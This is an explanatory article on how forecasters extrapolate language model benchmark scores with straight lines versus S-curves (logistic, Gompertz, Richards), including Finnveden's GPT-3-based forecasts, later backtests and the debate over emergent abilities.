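# Straight lines and S-curves in forecasts of language model benchmark accuracy

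## Benchmark accuracy, scale and the two curves

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a way of marking the answers, and developers use benchmarks to compare language models. Larger and newer models tend to score higher. Forecasters extend this trend to estimate when a model will reach a given accuracy, such as 90 percent. Many use either a straight line or a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again towards a ceiling.

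Suppose a developer trains four models, each with ten times the computation of the one before, and they answer 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent of a benchmark's questions correctly. A straight line runs through all four scores. The best-fitting logistic curve, the most common sigmoid in this work, comes within 0.4 percentage points of each score, a difference too small to see in the scatter of real scores. But the line reaches 95 percent after another 3.5 factors of ten in computation, while the logistic curve reaches it after 6.1, which is nearly 400 times as much computation.

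Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two copies of one language model by reinforcement learning, in which correct answers earn a reward. They fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the scores from the first 200 training steps, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable over that range. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the total computation. The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the copy also trained on coding levelled off on several tests, where the line overestimated its scores by a growing margin.

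### What a score measures

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a benchmark as a set of problems, each with a way of grading a solution, plus a protocol that fixes the prompt format and the method of sampling an answer. Accuracy is the expected share of problems that a model gets right under that protocol. The protocol can change accuracy a great deal. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software development tasks, with a simple scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools and feeds back the results). With the best public scaffold that Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues knew of, the same model scored 62.2 percent. A trend that mixes results from simple scaffolds with results from the best ones partly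 measures progress in scaffolds.

Accuracy must stay between 0 and 100 percent, but the computation that goes into a model has no comparable limit, so any curve that holds at every scale must bend somewhere. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a simple reason to expect an S-curve. They assume that accuracy rises roughly in proportion to a model's capability when the benchmark is neither far too hard nor far too easy for it, and that the transitions between these regimes are smooth. The middle of the curve is steeper when the questions are more similar in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them over a short range of capability.

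Guessing puts a floor under many scores. A model that picks at random on a four-option test will get about 25 percent, so 25 percent there means no more than 0 percent does on a test with open answers. To make such tests comparable, forecasters use normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

With a maximum of 100, a score of 90 percent on a four-option test normalises to (90 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 86.7 percent. A model that knew 86.7 percent of the answers and guessed at the rest would score about 90 percent. On a two-option test, the same score normalises to only 80 percent. It matters whether a forecaster means raw or normalised accuracy, because 90 percent normalised accuracy on the four-option test corresponds to a raw score of 92.5 percent. Lukas Finnveden used this normalisation in the 2020 forecast *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, and defined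 chance as the score from answering at random or always giving the most common answer. The maximum is also a matter of judgement, since wrong answer keys can hold it below 100.

Scores just above chance carry little information. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes fits that exclude every model scoring less than five points above chance, because the lowest scores varied more and disturbed the result. On harder tests, whole families of models can score this low. In one series that van Adrichem and colleagues studied, accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K stayed at the noise floor until training computation reached 10²² arithmetic operations. The scores of the smaller models therefore showed no trend to extrapolate, even though the models differed from one another.

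### Three horizontal axes

Forecasts plot accuracy on the vertical axis and scale on the horizontal axis. Scale here means training compute, prediction loss or release date, depending on the forecaster's choice, and each choice brings its own assumptions.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Forecasters plot its logarithm, so equal steps along the axis multiply compute by the same factor; a factor of ten is one order of magnitude. This axis works best within a family of models that share one recipe and differ only in size. Comparing different families this way requires an operation to yield the same improvement in each, which is often not the case. Developers commonly train small models on more data than would be efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Pimpale and colleagues correct for this by converting each model's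 compute into the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction loss. Their figure still omits compute used in later training stages and in long reasoning when the model answers. The axis is also hard to use in practice because developers no longer publish training compute for most leading models.

Prediction loss measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, which is its basic training task. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls roughly as a power law of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. The loss must level off before it reaches zero.

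Under a power law, the logarithm of the loss is a linear function of the logarithm of compute. A forecaster can therefore fit accuracy against log loss and convert to compute afterwards without changing the shape of the curve. Finnveden did this because all the GPT-3 models he was working with were trained on the same amount of text, which was far more than was efficient for the small ones, so a plot against model size would have made the small models look too good. His method assumes that two models with equal loss are about equally good at other tasks, however they reached that loss.

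Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. Two models can have the same average loss but spread it quite differently over easy and hard tokens. The team built a small neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracies and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, against 3.56 for logistic curves fitted to average loss. The logistic curves had the advantage of using the true future loss, but the comparison is still not quite fair to average loss because the network also used past accuracies. A more telling result is that a cut-down version of the network given past accuracies and average loss did worse on eight of ten standard tasks than one given past accuracies alone. For a model partway through training, past accuracy on a task may therefore be a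 better guide than average loss. A forecaster predicting the accuracy of a much larger model has no past accuracies to use, so average loss is still useful for that purpose.

Release date is the easiest of the three to obtain but the hardest to interpret, because time itself does not make a model better. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge this. They use dates because they are public, and treat them as a stand-in for training compute and the quality of methods, which have grown together. Epoch AI's regularly updated page *Trends in AI* gives the growth of training compute for leading language models as fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods have been reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year, but their estimates across the three model families they could use ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold.

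For the four invented models, if compute grows fivefold a year and methods do not improve, the straight line reaches 95 percent in 5 years and the logistic curve in 8.7. If better methods add a sixfold yearly gain, the central estimate, those times fall to 2.4 and 4.1 years. As the assumed gain rises from none to fiftyfold, the straight line's time falls from 5 years to 1.5. This 3.5-year difference is larger than the 1.7 years between the two curves at the central estimate.

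Multiplying the two rates also treats them as independent, and they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly extrapolated, that most of the measured gain from methods between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. If so, a slowdown in compute would also slow the apparent progress in methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the gain credited to better algorithms may come from better data. A trend over time assumes that compute, algorithms and data together keep improving at their past pace. The pace picked up in late 2024, and Ho and colleagues find that a straight-line forecast of general capability made that September would have been slightly too low, probably because models trained to reason at length arrived just afterwards.

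### The line, the logistic curve and the logit

Write x for scale, counted in orders of magnitude of compute, and p for accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1. The straight line is

p = a + bx

where a is the accuracy at x = 0 and b is the gain per order of magnitude. With the smallest of the four invented models at x = 0, a is 0.30 and b is 0.10. Nothing in the formula stops the line at 1, and at x = 7 it passes through 100 percent and carries on. No one believes that part. A forecaster who uses a line is betting that it holds as far as the milestone.

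The logistic curve is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

The midpoint m is the scale at which accuracy is 50 percent, and changing it slides the whole curve left or right. The steepness k governs how much compute the climb takes. For the four models the best fit has m = 2.0 and k = 0.42. In this plain form the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1, so it suits normalised accuracy or a test with open answers. A floor f and a ceiling c go in like this:

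p = f + (c − f) / (1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

Authors write the logistic curve in several ways. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses a ceiling A, a steepness B and a midpoint C_mid, and Cheng and colleagues write the rising part as 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B), where C is compute. This is a logistic function of the logarithm of C.

The slope of the plain logistic curve at accuracy p is k·p(1 − p). *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) uses this relation to explain why equal underlying progress produces smaller score gains near saturation. The relation also explains why the logistic curve and the straight line are hard to tell apart in the middle. Between 30 and 60 percent accuracy, the fitted logistic curve gains 8.7 to 10.4 points per order of magnitude, while the line always gains 10. The logistic curve gains only 3.7 points per order of magnitude at 90 percent accuracy and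 0.4 at 99 percent.

A transformation called the logit makes the logistic curve straight. The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), and for the plain logistic curve they equal exp(k(x − m)). Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(x − m)

which is a straight line in x with slope k. So both forecasters extend a straight line, one on a scale of percentage points and the other on a scale of log-odds. On the log-odds scale 50 percent sits at 0, 90 percent at 2.20 and 99 percent at 4.60, with 100 percent infinitely far away. Under a logistic curve, going from 90 to 99 percent takes slightly more compute than going from 50 to 90. For the four invented models the milestones fall as follows.

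| Milestone | Logit | Further orders of magnitude, straight line | Further orders of magnitude, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.9 | 10.0 |

Results on real benchmarks do not consistently favor either the straight line or the logistic curve. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted both to the best score achieved up to each date and compared them by AIC, which measures fit and penalizes extra parameters; lower is better. The two were nearly tied on the general-knowledge test MMLU (25.9 for the logistic curve, 27.0 for the line) and on GSM8K (44.3 for the logistic curve, 43.5 for the line). The logistic curve did clearly better on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (16.7 against 29.6), and the line did better on the competition mathematics of MATH (36.0 against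 43.5). About half of the margin on MATH comes from the penalty for the two extra parameters in Krakauer's version of the logistic curve. Each comparison is based on seven to ten scores.

### The inflection point

An S-curve gets steeper up to its inflection point and then flattens. The inflection point has a position, which is the scale where it occurs, and a height, which is the accuracy at that scale. On the logistic curve, the position is m, which the data may determine well or badly. The formula fixes the height halfway between floor and ceiling. That is 50 percent on the plain curve, as it was for the sigmoids in Finnveden's forecast, and a raw score of 62.5 percent on a four-option test with a ceiling of 100. Other sigmoids have inflection points at other heights. In the case of the four models, the fit used the scores to place the inflection point at the scale of the third model,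 but its height of 50 percent, rather than 70 or 80, came from the choice of a logistic curve.

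## The 2020 extrapolation of GPT-3's scores

In May 2020, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which reports scores on the same tests for GPT-3 and seven smaller language models of the same design. The eight models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and each trained on 300 billion tokens. In the few-shot setting, the prompt contained solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new question, and the model's parameters did not change.

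Later that year Lukas Finnveden used the few-shot scores to estimate how much more compute a model would need to get nearly everything right. He hoped the estimate would help predict when AI could take over work such as customer service and research assistance.

### Eleven categories on one axis

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* sorts the tests into the GPT-3 paper's eleven categories: translation, question answering, common sense, reading comprehension, cloze and completion (finishing a passage), Winograd tasks (deciding what a pronoun refers to), the SuperGLUE suite, ANLI, arithmetic, unscrambling words, and SAT analogies. Finnveden normalised the scores in each category between chance and a maximum. He had to guess many of the maxima. Where researchers had measured human performance, he set the maximum about five percent above it. He found no good data for translation, so he set its maximum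 at 55 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

He also drew an average that weighted all categories equally. A plain average over benchmarks would have given too much weight to the sudden rise in arithmetic, which has ten benchmarks, while a typical category has about 4.5. He called equal weights "hardly ideal", since this gives one set of SAT questions as much weight as the eight tests of SuperGLUE.

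The horizontal axis was the logarithm of prediction loss. To turn a loss into a compute requirement, Finnveden needed a scaling law, and the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues contains two that contradict each other at large scales. Their compute law gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, assuming unlimited data. Their data law gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained to convergence on D tokens. Training has to process every token at least once, which takes about 6ND operations, so the data law also implies a minimum compute for each loss. At around a trillion parameters, this minimum exceeds the compute predicted by the compute law.

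The most likely explanation was that larger models learn more from each pass over the data and so need fewer passes, though never fewer than one. Finnveden therefore assumed a single pass, which takes 6ND operations, for models above a trillion parameters. The resulting estimates are uncertain by a sizeable factor. OpenAI used about six times as much compute on GPT-3 as this method gives for GPT-3's loss, and a different set of constants from the same paper raises the estimates two- to fivefold.

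### Why he drew both curves

Finnveden expected scores to follow some kind of S-curve, with models guessing at first, improving quickly as they learned useful rules of thumb, and then slowly approaching a limit. Because the scores were noisy, he thought he would need many from beyond the bend to locate it, and he had none. So he fitted both straight lines and sigmoids that ran from 0 to 100 percent with an inflection point at 50 percent.

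Some categories suited neither curve, as these scores from the GPT-3 paper show.

| Parameters | DROP, one example | Two-digit addition, few-shot | ANLI round 1, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 11.7 | 2.0 | 32.1 |
| 350 million | 18.1 | 4.1 | 32.5 |
| 760 million | 20.9 | 3.5 | 30.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 23.0 | 4.5 | 32.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 26.4 | 8.9 | 33.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 27.3 | 11.9 | 33.1 |
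| 13 billion | 29.2 | 55.5 | 33.3 |
| 175 billion | 34.3 | 100.0 | 36.8 |

Scores on DROP, a reading test that often requires some arithmetic, rise steadily. They are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlap with the right answer. Addition scores barely change across the six smallest models and then jump. Finnveden attributed such jumps to the narrowness of the task, because a model that finds the trick can apply it every time. A commenter blamed the way models split numbers and words into tokens, which hides individual digits and letters from them. On ANLI, where a model must judge whether a statement agrees with a text, guessing scores about 33 percent and only the largest model does visibly better. People wrote the ANLI questions specifically to fool a language model.

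Finnveden left ANLI, arithmetic and unscrambling out of the straight-line forecasts because they were clearly not on linear trends. He left only ANLI out of the sigmoid forecasts, and he kept all three in the average.

He thought the straight lines would reach milestones above 90 percent too soon on most datasets, because he expected progress to slow before then. He would not have been shocked if they did well up to that point. The sigmoids were his median guess, but he thought they were more likely to underestimate performance than to overestimate it. The scores still looked quite straight and he thought they might stay that way up to 80 or 90 percent, but the sigmoids began to bend almost immediately. He called this speculation that "could go either way".

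### The compute estimates

By the 6ND formula, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Finnveden concluded that near-optimal scores across the benchmarks would require at least about 1,000 times as much compute, or roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations, costing about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought a hundredfold increase would probably not be enough, but another hundredfold after that might be. He also thought that simply scaling up the same kind of model would more likely than not reach those scores with 100,000 to 1 million times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

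These figures assume the methods of 2020. He cut the estimated cost about tenfold after allowing for better software, which would lower it, and possible data shortages, which would raise it. Cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years would cut it about tenfold again, to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

He judged that developers could use at least ten times as many tokens as the trillion or so in Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text. This estimate was cautious. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a training run of 45 trillion tokens, although that count includes images and repeated material.

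### PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Finnveden revisited the forecast twice, and in 2023 he collected the three posts in a series, also called *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. In April 2022 he added PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. Google had not reported PaLM's loss, so he inferred it from the model's size and data. He fitted the sigmoids only to the GPT-3 models, so the comparison with PaLM was a real backtest.

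PaLM's average fell right on the trend. Finnveden saw little significance in this because the equal weights behind the average were arbitrary. He had also expected two years of better methods to push PaLM above a trend based on GPT-3, so a score on the trend was mildly disappointing. He conceded that he had never had a strong reason to use sigmoids in particular.

An extension of less than one order of magnitude could not distinguish a line from a sigmoid, because the two stay close together over such a short distance. Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* reports that PaLM's average score on 58 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, rose in a straight line with the logarithm of scale. That result also fits either curve, because a sigmoid looks straight around its middle. Google took it as a sign that gains from scale had not yet levelled off.

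For the update of May 2023, Finnveden replaced the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues with the Chinchilla laws, which DeepMind had published the year before. DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. The Chinchilla formula is

reducible loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where reducible loss is the part of the loss that more parameters and more data can remove. Under these laws a model needs less compute to reach a given loss, so the forecast moved closer before Finnveden had added a single new score. One reader had estimated by eye in 2022 that the saving would be a hundredfold at the scales in question. Finnveden replied that this was too simple, because his own projection already assumed that data would have to grow faster than the compute law implied.

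He converted the GPT-3 models' measured losses in two steps, first to the model size and data that the older laws would require, and then to a Chinchilla loss. He did this rather than put the models directly into the formula because he doubted that OpenAI had tuned the small ones well enough to benefit from all the text they were trained on. For the smallest models, the two approaches differ by a factor of about four in compute.

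PaLM-2 was harder to place on the trend because its size and data were known only from a press leak. Finnveden estimated that its training compute was between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. PaLM-2's average score was slightly above the trend at the lower bound and slightly below it at the upper bound. For GPT-4, he used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks, and he compared these with sigmoids fitted to the scores of GPT-3 and PaLM.

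| Model | Above trend | On trend | Below trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | SuperGLUE | Common sense, reading | Cloze and completion, Winograd, question answering |
| PaLM-2 | Much the same pattern as PaLM | | |
| GPT-4 | ARC (school science) | HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | WinoGrande (pronouns), DROP |

GPT-4's average was on trend too. Finnveden again considered this result slightly weak, since better methods and further training should have made the model perform as if it had used more compute than it did. The worry that sigmoids would underestimate performance had not come true by 2023, at least on average.

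A reader concluded from the GPT-4 graph that 95 percent was less than two orders of magnitude away. Finnveden preferred the graph with only GPT-3 and PaLM, which covered far more benchmarks, and estimated from it that 90 percent was about one order of magnitude away and 95 percent about three. If the average itself followed a logistic curve with that spacing, its steepness would be about 0.37 per order of magnitude, and 99 percent would be more than four orders of magnitude beyond 95 percent. Another reader proposed replacing sigmoids with broken neural scaling laws, a more flexible family of curves.

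### The scores of 2026

The sigmoids have come closer to actual scores than the lines so far, but the evidence is thin. A clean test would need few-shot scores in all eleven categories from a model with known compute, and the available scores are scattered. Epoch AI relies on developers' self-reported scores for HellaSwag, WinoGrande, TriviaQA, ANLI and SuperGLUE. Its benchmarking hub covers only the chat version of each model, whereas GPT-3 in 2020 was a base model, trained only to predict text.

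*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on a model by the American developer Arcee, do give scores for base models. The table's normalised column assumes a maximum of 100, but Finnveden sometimes used a different maximum.

| Test | Base model | Examples in prompt | Score | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Trinity Large | 5 | 90.1 | 86.8 |
| HellaSwag | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
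| HellaSwag | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 87.2 | 82.9 |
| TriviaQA | Trinity Large | 5 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| WinoGrande | Trinity Large | 5 | 80.8 | 61.6 |
| DROP | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 87.9 | 87.9 |

DROP allows the closest comparison, because GPT-3 was also tested on it with one example in the prompt. V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 14 times GPT-3's compute. A simplified version of Finnveden's 2023 method applies the Chinchilla formula directly to the eight GPT-3 models and fits a line and a sigmoid to their one-example DROP scores. At 14 times GPT-3's compute, the line predicts a score of about 42 and the sigmoid about 45. V4.1-Flash actually scores 87.9, so both forecasts, which hold the methods of 2020 fixed, are far too low.

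Better methods can account for most of the difference. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of sixfold a year, these methods add nearly five orders of magnitude over the six years and four months between GPT-3 and V4.1-Flash. The line then predicts about 76 and the sigmoid about 83. The sigmoid is closer, and it is higher than the line because GPT-3's DROP scores were all below 50, where a sigmoid is still getting steeper. But the assumed rate of improvement matters much more than the choice of curve. At fiftyfold a year, the top of Ho and colleagues' range, the sigmoid predicts about 98 and the line passes 100.

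HellaSwag is the better test of what happens above 90 percent. LLM Stats' *HellaSwag*, a public leaderboard, lists GPT-4 at 95.3, which normalises to 93.7, and Finnveden had found that score to be in line with his sigmoid. A straight line from there would pass 100 percent before compute had grown tenfold, even at the DROP line's slope of 7 points per order of magnitude. On another leaderboard, LLM Reference's *HellaSwag*, the best score with ten examples was 96.4 in March 2026. So progress appears to have slowed, as Finnveden expected. This may be partly because developers have lost interest. The top three models on LLM Stats all date from 2023 or 2024, and LLM Reference does not record who ran the test behind the 96.4. Faulty questions could also be lowering scores.

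Trinity Large's normalised score on WinoGrande, a two-option test, is 61.6, which is far from any milestone. Finnveden estimated that near-optimal scores across all the benchmarks would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3. V4.1-Flash used only about one order of magnitude more, and GPT-4 less than two, so none of these results refutes the estimate.

The two DeepSeek results are also hard to reconcile with each other. On HellaSwag, V4.1-Flash is eight points behind GPT-4, a model more than three years older that used about five times the compute. But on DROP, it is far above any extrapolation of GPT-3's scores at equal compute. If better methods simply lowered the loss, which is the assumption behind Finnveden's axis, both scores should have risen together. DeepSeek partly credits better selection of training data for the model's results, and a change in the data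 can help with one kind of question much more than another.

Prompting accounts for some of the mismatch. V4.1-Flash was tested on HellaSwag with no examples in the prompt, and examples can change scores a lot. GPT-3's DROP score rose from 23.6 with none to 34.3 with one and 36.5 with twenty. Test questions may also have leaked into the training text. Brown and colleagues checked for leaks in 2020 and found little effect on most datasets, but they withheld or flagged the results for a few. The tests have since been on the web for six more years.

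A reader of the 2023 post also pointed out that developers were about to train single models on text, images and video together, so some of the compute would go into skills that these benchmarks do not measure. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on both text and images, with one token of mixed text and images for every seven of plain text. The model's total compute therefore overstates the compute used to train it to read and answer text, by an amount that no one has measured.

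## What decides the height of the inflection point

Finnveden's sigmoids had their inflection point at 50 percent because of their formula, but other common S-curves have theirs at other heights. The height affects forecasts because if two curves fit the same early scores and share a ceiling, the one with the lower inflection point usually reaches 90 percent later.

### Gompertz and Richards curves

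The Gompertz curve is

p = c · exp(−exp(−k(x − m)))

where c is the ceiling, k the steepness and m the position of the bend. At x = m the inner exponential equals 1, so p is c/e, or 36.8 percent of the ceiling. On a four-option test with a floor of 25 and a ceiling of 100, the bend comes at a raw score of 52.6 percent, against 62.5 percent for the logistic curve. Benjamin Gompertz devised the formula to describe human mortality. Biologists took it up for the growth of animals and tumours because it happened to fit, according to *Biological and statistical interpretation of size-at-age, mixed-effects models of growth*. Nothing in that history gives a reason to expect benchmark scores to bend at 37 percent.

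The generalised logistic curve, or Richards curve, has an extra constant s that sets the height of the bend:

p = c · (1 + (s − 1) · exp(−k(x − m)))^(1/(1 − s))

At the inflection point, x = m, the curve's height is s^(1/(1 − s)) times the ceiling. When s = 2, the curve is the ordinary logistic curve, and its inflection point is at 50 percent of the ceiling. As s approaches 1, it becomes the Gompertz curve. An s of about 12 puts the inflection point at 80 percent of the ceiling.

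A forecaster could estimate s from the scores, but that takes a lot of data. Inauen, Lautz and colleagues (2025), in *A general Richards family growth curve fit in European livestock*, had 231 average body weights for beef cattle, none of them from fully grown animals. A curve that bends at 29.6 percent of adult weight had an AIC of 1776.0 and the Gompertz curve had an AIC of 1779.3, which only mildly favors the lower bend. Yet the first curve put the ceiling, adult weight, at about 715 kg, and the Gompertz curve put it at 658 kg.

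Benchmark forecasters have far fewer data points. On HumanEval, a programming test, Krakauer had ten record scores. The Gompertz curve fit them with an AIC of 34.7 and the logistic curve with 35.8, where lower is better. That gap is too small to show whether the inflection point was at 37 percent of the ceiling, as in a Gompertz curve, or at 50 percent, as in a logistic curve. The fitted Gompertz curve also had a ceiling of 104 percent, which no model can score. For the four invented models that scored 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent, a Gompertz curve with its ceiling at 100 percent fits as closely as the logistic curve but reaches 95 percent after 8.1 further orders of magnitude instead of 6.1.

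Even a forecaster who knew the height of the bend would not know the rest of the curve. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) write the growth rate of a sigmoid y as k · H(y) · y, where H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. The curve bends where H(y) · y is largest. If H falls linearly as y rises, the curve is logistic. They then draw several curves with the same ceiling that are identical up to a bend at half the ceiling but have different damping above it. Some approach the ceiling much more slowly than others.

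### Questions of different difficulty

In one simple account of why scores bend, each question has a difficulty, meaning the scale at which models begin to answer it correctly, and every larger model answers it correctly too. Accuracy at a given scale is then the share of questions whose difficulty lies below that scale, so the accuracy curve is the cumulative distribution of the difficulties.

An S-curve is steepest at the most common question difficulty, so its inflection point is there. The height of that point is the share of questions that are easier. The table shows accuracy for three invented tests without guessing. On the first, difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 4 orders of magnitude. On the second, they follow a normal distribution (a symmetric bell) centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The third keeps 90 percent of the second test's questions and replaces the rest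 with very hard ones, centred at 6 with a standard deviation of 2.

| Scale (orders of magnitude) | Evenly spread | Bell-shaped | Bell plus very hard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 25 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 50 | 50.0 | 45.2 |
| 3 | 75 | 84.1 | 76.4 |
| 4 | 100 | 97.7 | 89.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 99.9 | 93.0 |
| 6 | 100 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| 8 | 100 | 100.0 | 98.4 |

If question difficulties are evenly spaced, accuracy rises in a straight line with abrupt ends, a shape that Epoch AI has compared with a sigmoid on real scores. For the four invented models, the straight-line forecast is exactly right if difficulties are spread evenly from three orders of magnitude below the smallest model to seven above it. That would be an unusual test, but many less even distributions would produce nearly the same line over the middle of the range.

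A symmetric bell gives an S-curve with its inflection point at 50 percent. If the bell is a logistic distribution, accuracy follows the logistic curve exactly. The normal distribution has thinner tails, so it contains fewer extremely hard questions. A normal bell fitted to the four invented models comes within 0.3 points of every score and also puts the inflection point at 50 percent, but its curve reaches 99 percent after 8.0 further orders of magnitude, compared with 10.0 for the logistic curve.

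Many tests probably have lopsided distributions of question difficulty. A long tail of hard questions puts the most common difficulty below the median, which lowers the inflection point. The Gompertz curve is the cumulative distribution for one such case, so a forecaster who picks it is in effect assuming a tail of hard questions. The mirror image of that distribution, with the long tail on the easy side, raises the inflection point to 63 percent.

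On the third test, the inflection point hardly moves, staying at about 45 percent, but accuracy rises much more slowly near the top of the curve. It reaches 95 percent at a scale of 6.0, compared with 3.6 for the plain bell, and 99 percent at 8.6, compared with 4.3. Between scales 4 and 5, it rises only from 89.5 to 93.0 percent. This slow stretch is almost impossible to predict from the lower scores, and from those two scores a forecaster could easily mistake it for a ceiling in the low nineties.

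On this account, the people who write a test largely determine the shape of its accuracy curve. That would explain why scores stayed near chance for longer on ANLI, which has deliberately tricky questions, than on most tests.

A real model's probability of answering a question correctly rises over a range of scales rather than jumping at one exact scale, which rounds off the corners of the straight line and widens the bells. Larger models also sometimes do worse on some questions, which is a more serious difficulty. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) groups questions by difficulty on tasks where overall scores stay flat and then jump. As models grow, performance on the hard questions falls and then recovers, while performance on the easy ones rises, dips and then rises for good. The two trends roughly cancel while the overall score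 is flat, and the score jumps when performance on the easy questions starts to rise again.

The paper's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, exploits this. It fits separate trends to the easy and the hard questions using only models from before the jump, then extends both trends and combines them into a forecast of the total. The paper tests it against a sigmoid on three datasets. Splitting the questions is appealing because a sigmoid fitted to flat totals has almost no trend to extend. But the paper advises against predicting a coming jump from any one of its methods alone. The approach also needs results for individual questions, which developers rarely publish for their largest models.

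### How scoring moves the bend

A partly correct answer adds nothing to accuracy. If a question takes five independent steps, each with chance q of success, the chance of a fully correct answer is q⁵.

| Success rate per step | All five steps correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 87.1% | 50% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 97.9% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.8% | 99% |

If a question takes five independent steps and every step must be right, a model needs about 87 percent success on each step to answer half the questions correctly. Below about 50 percent per step, even large improvements barely raise the final score.

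If success on each step follows a logistic curve, the score on tasks that require all n steps to succeed has its inflection point at a height of (n/(n + 1))ⁿ. This is 50 percent for one step and 40 percent for five, and it approaches the Gompertz curve's 36.8 percent as n grows. The curve is a Richards curve with s = 1 + 1/n, so in this setting the extra constant depends on how many steps must succeed. More lenient scoring raises the inflection point, to 60 percent if a question counts as solved when any one of five independent attempts succeeds.

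This arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They conclude that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models. If that holds for a benchmark, neither the line nor the sigmoid is useful for forecasting its scores until the jump has begun.

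Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute apparent jumps in accuracy to how answers are scored. For illustration, they assume that loss per token falls as a power law of the number of parameters N. The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), where α is negative and c is a constant, and the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly that number raised to the power L. Plotted against the logarithm of N, this is a Gompertz curve. A longer answer shifts the whole curve to the right on this axis without making it steeper, so small models end up on the flat part at the bottom.

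"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" acknowledges that tokens are not really independent, but the pattern still appeared when four GPT-3 models were tested on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Scored by exact answers, the models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. Scored by edit distance, which counts how many tokens are wrong, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. Adding more test questions also showed that the small models scored above chance. Five independent steps that each succeed 30 percent of the time would all succeed only about 0.2 percent of the time, an accuracy too low for a test of 100 questions to measure.

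In published results on BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues found that two scoring rules accounted for over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities. One was exact match, and the other gave credit on multiple-choice questions only if the model rated the correct option most likely. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities, the jumps they were studying disappeared.

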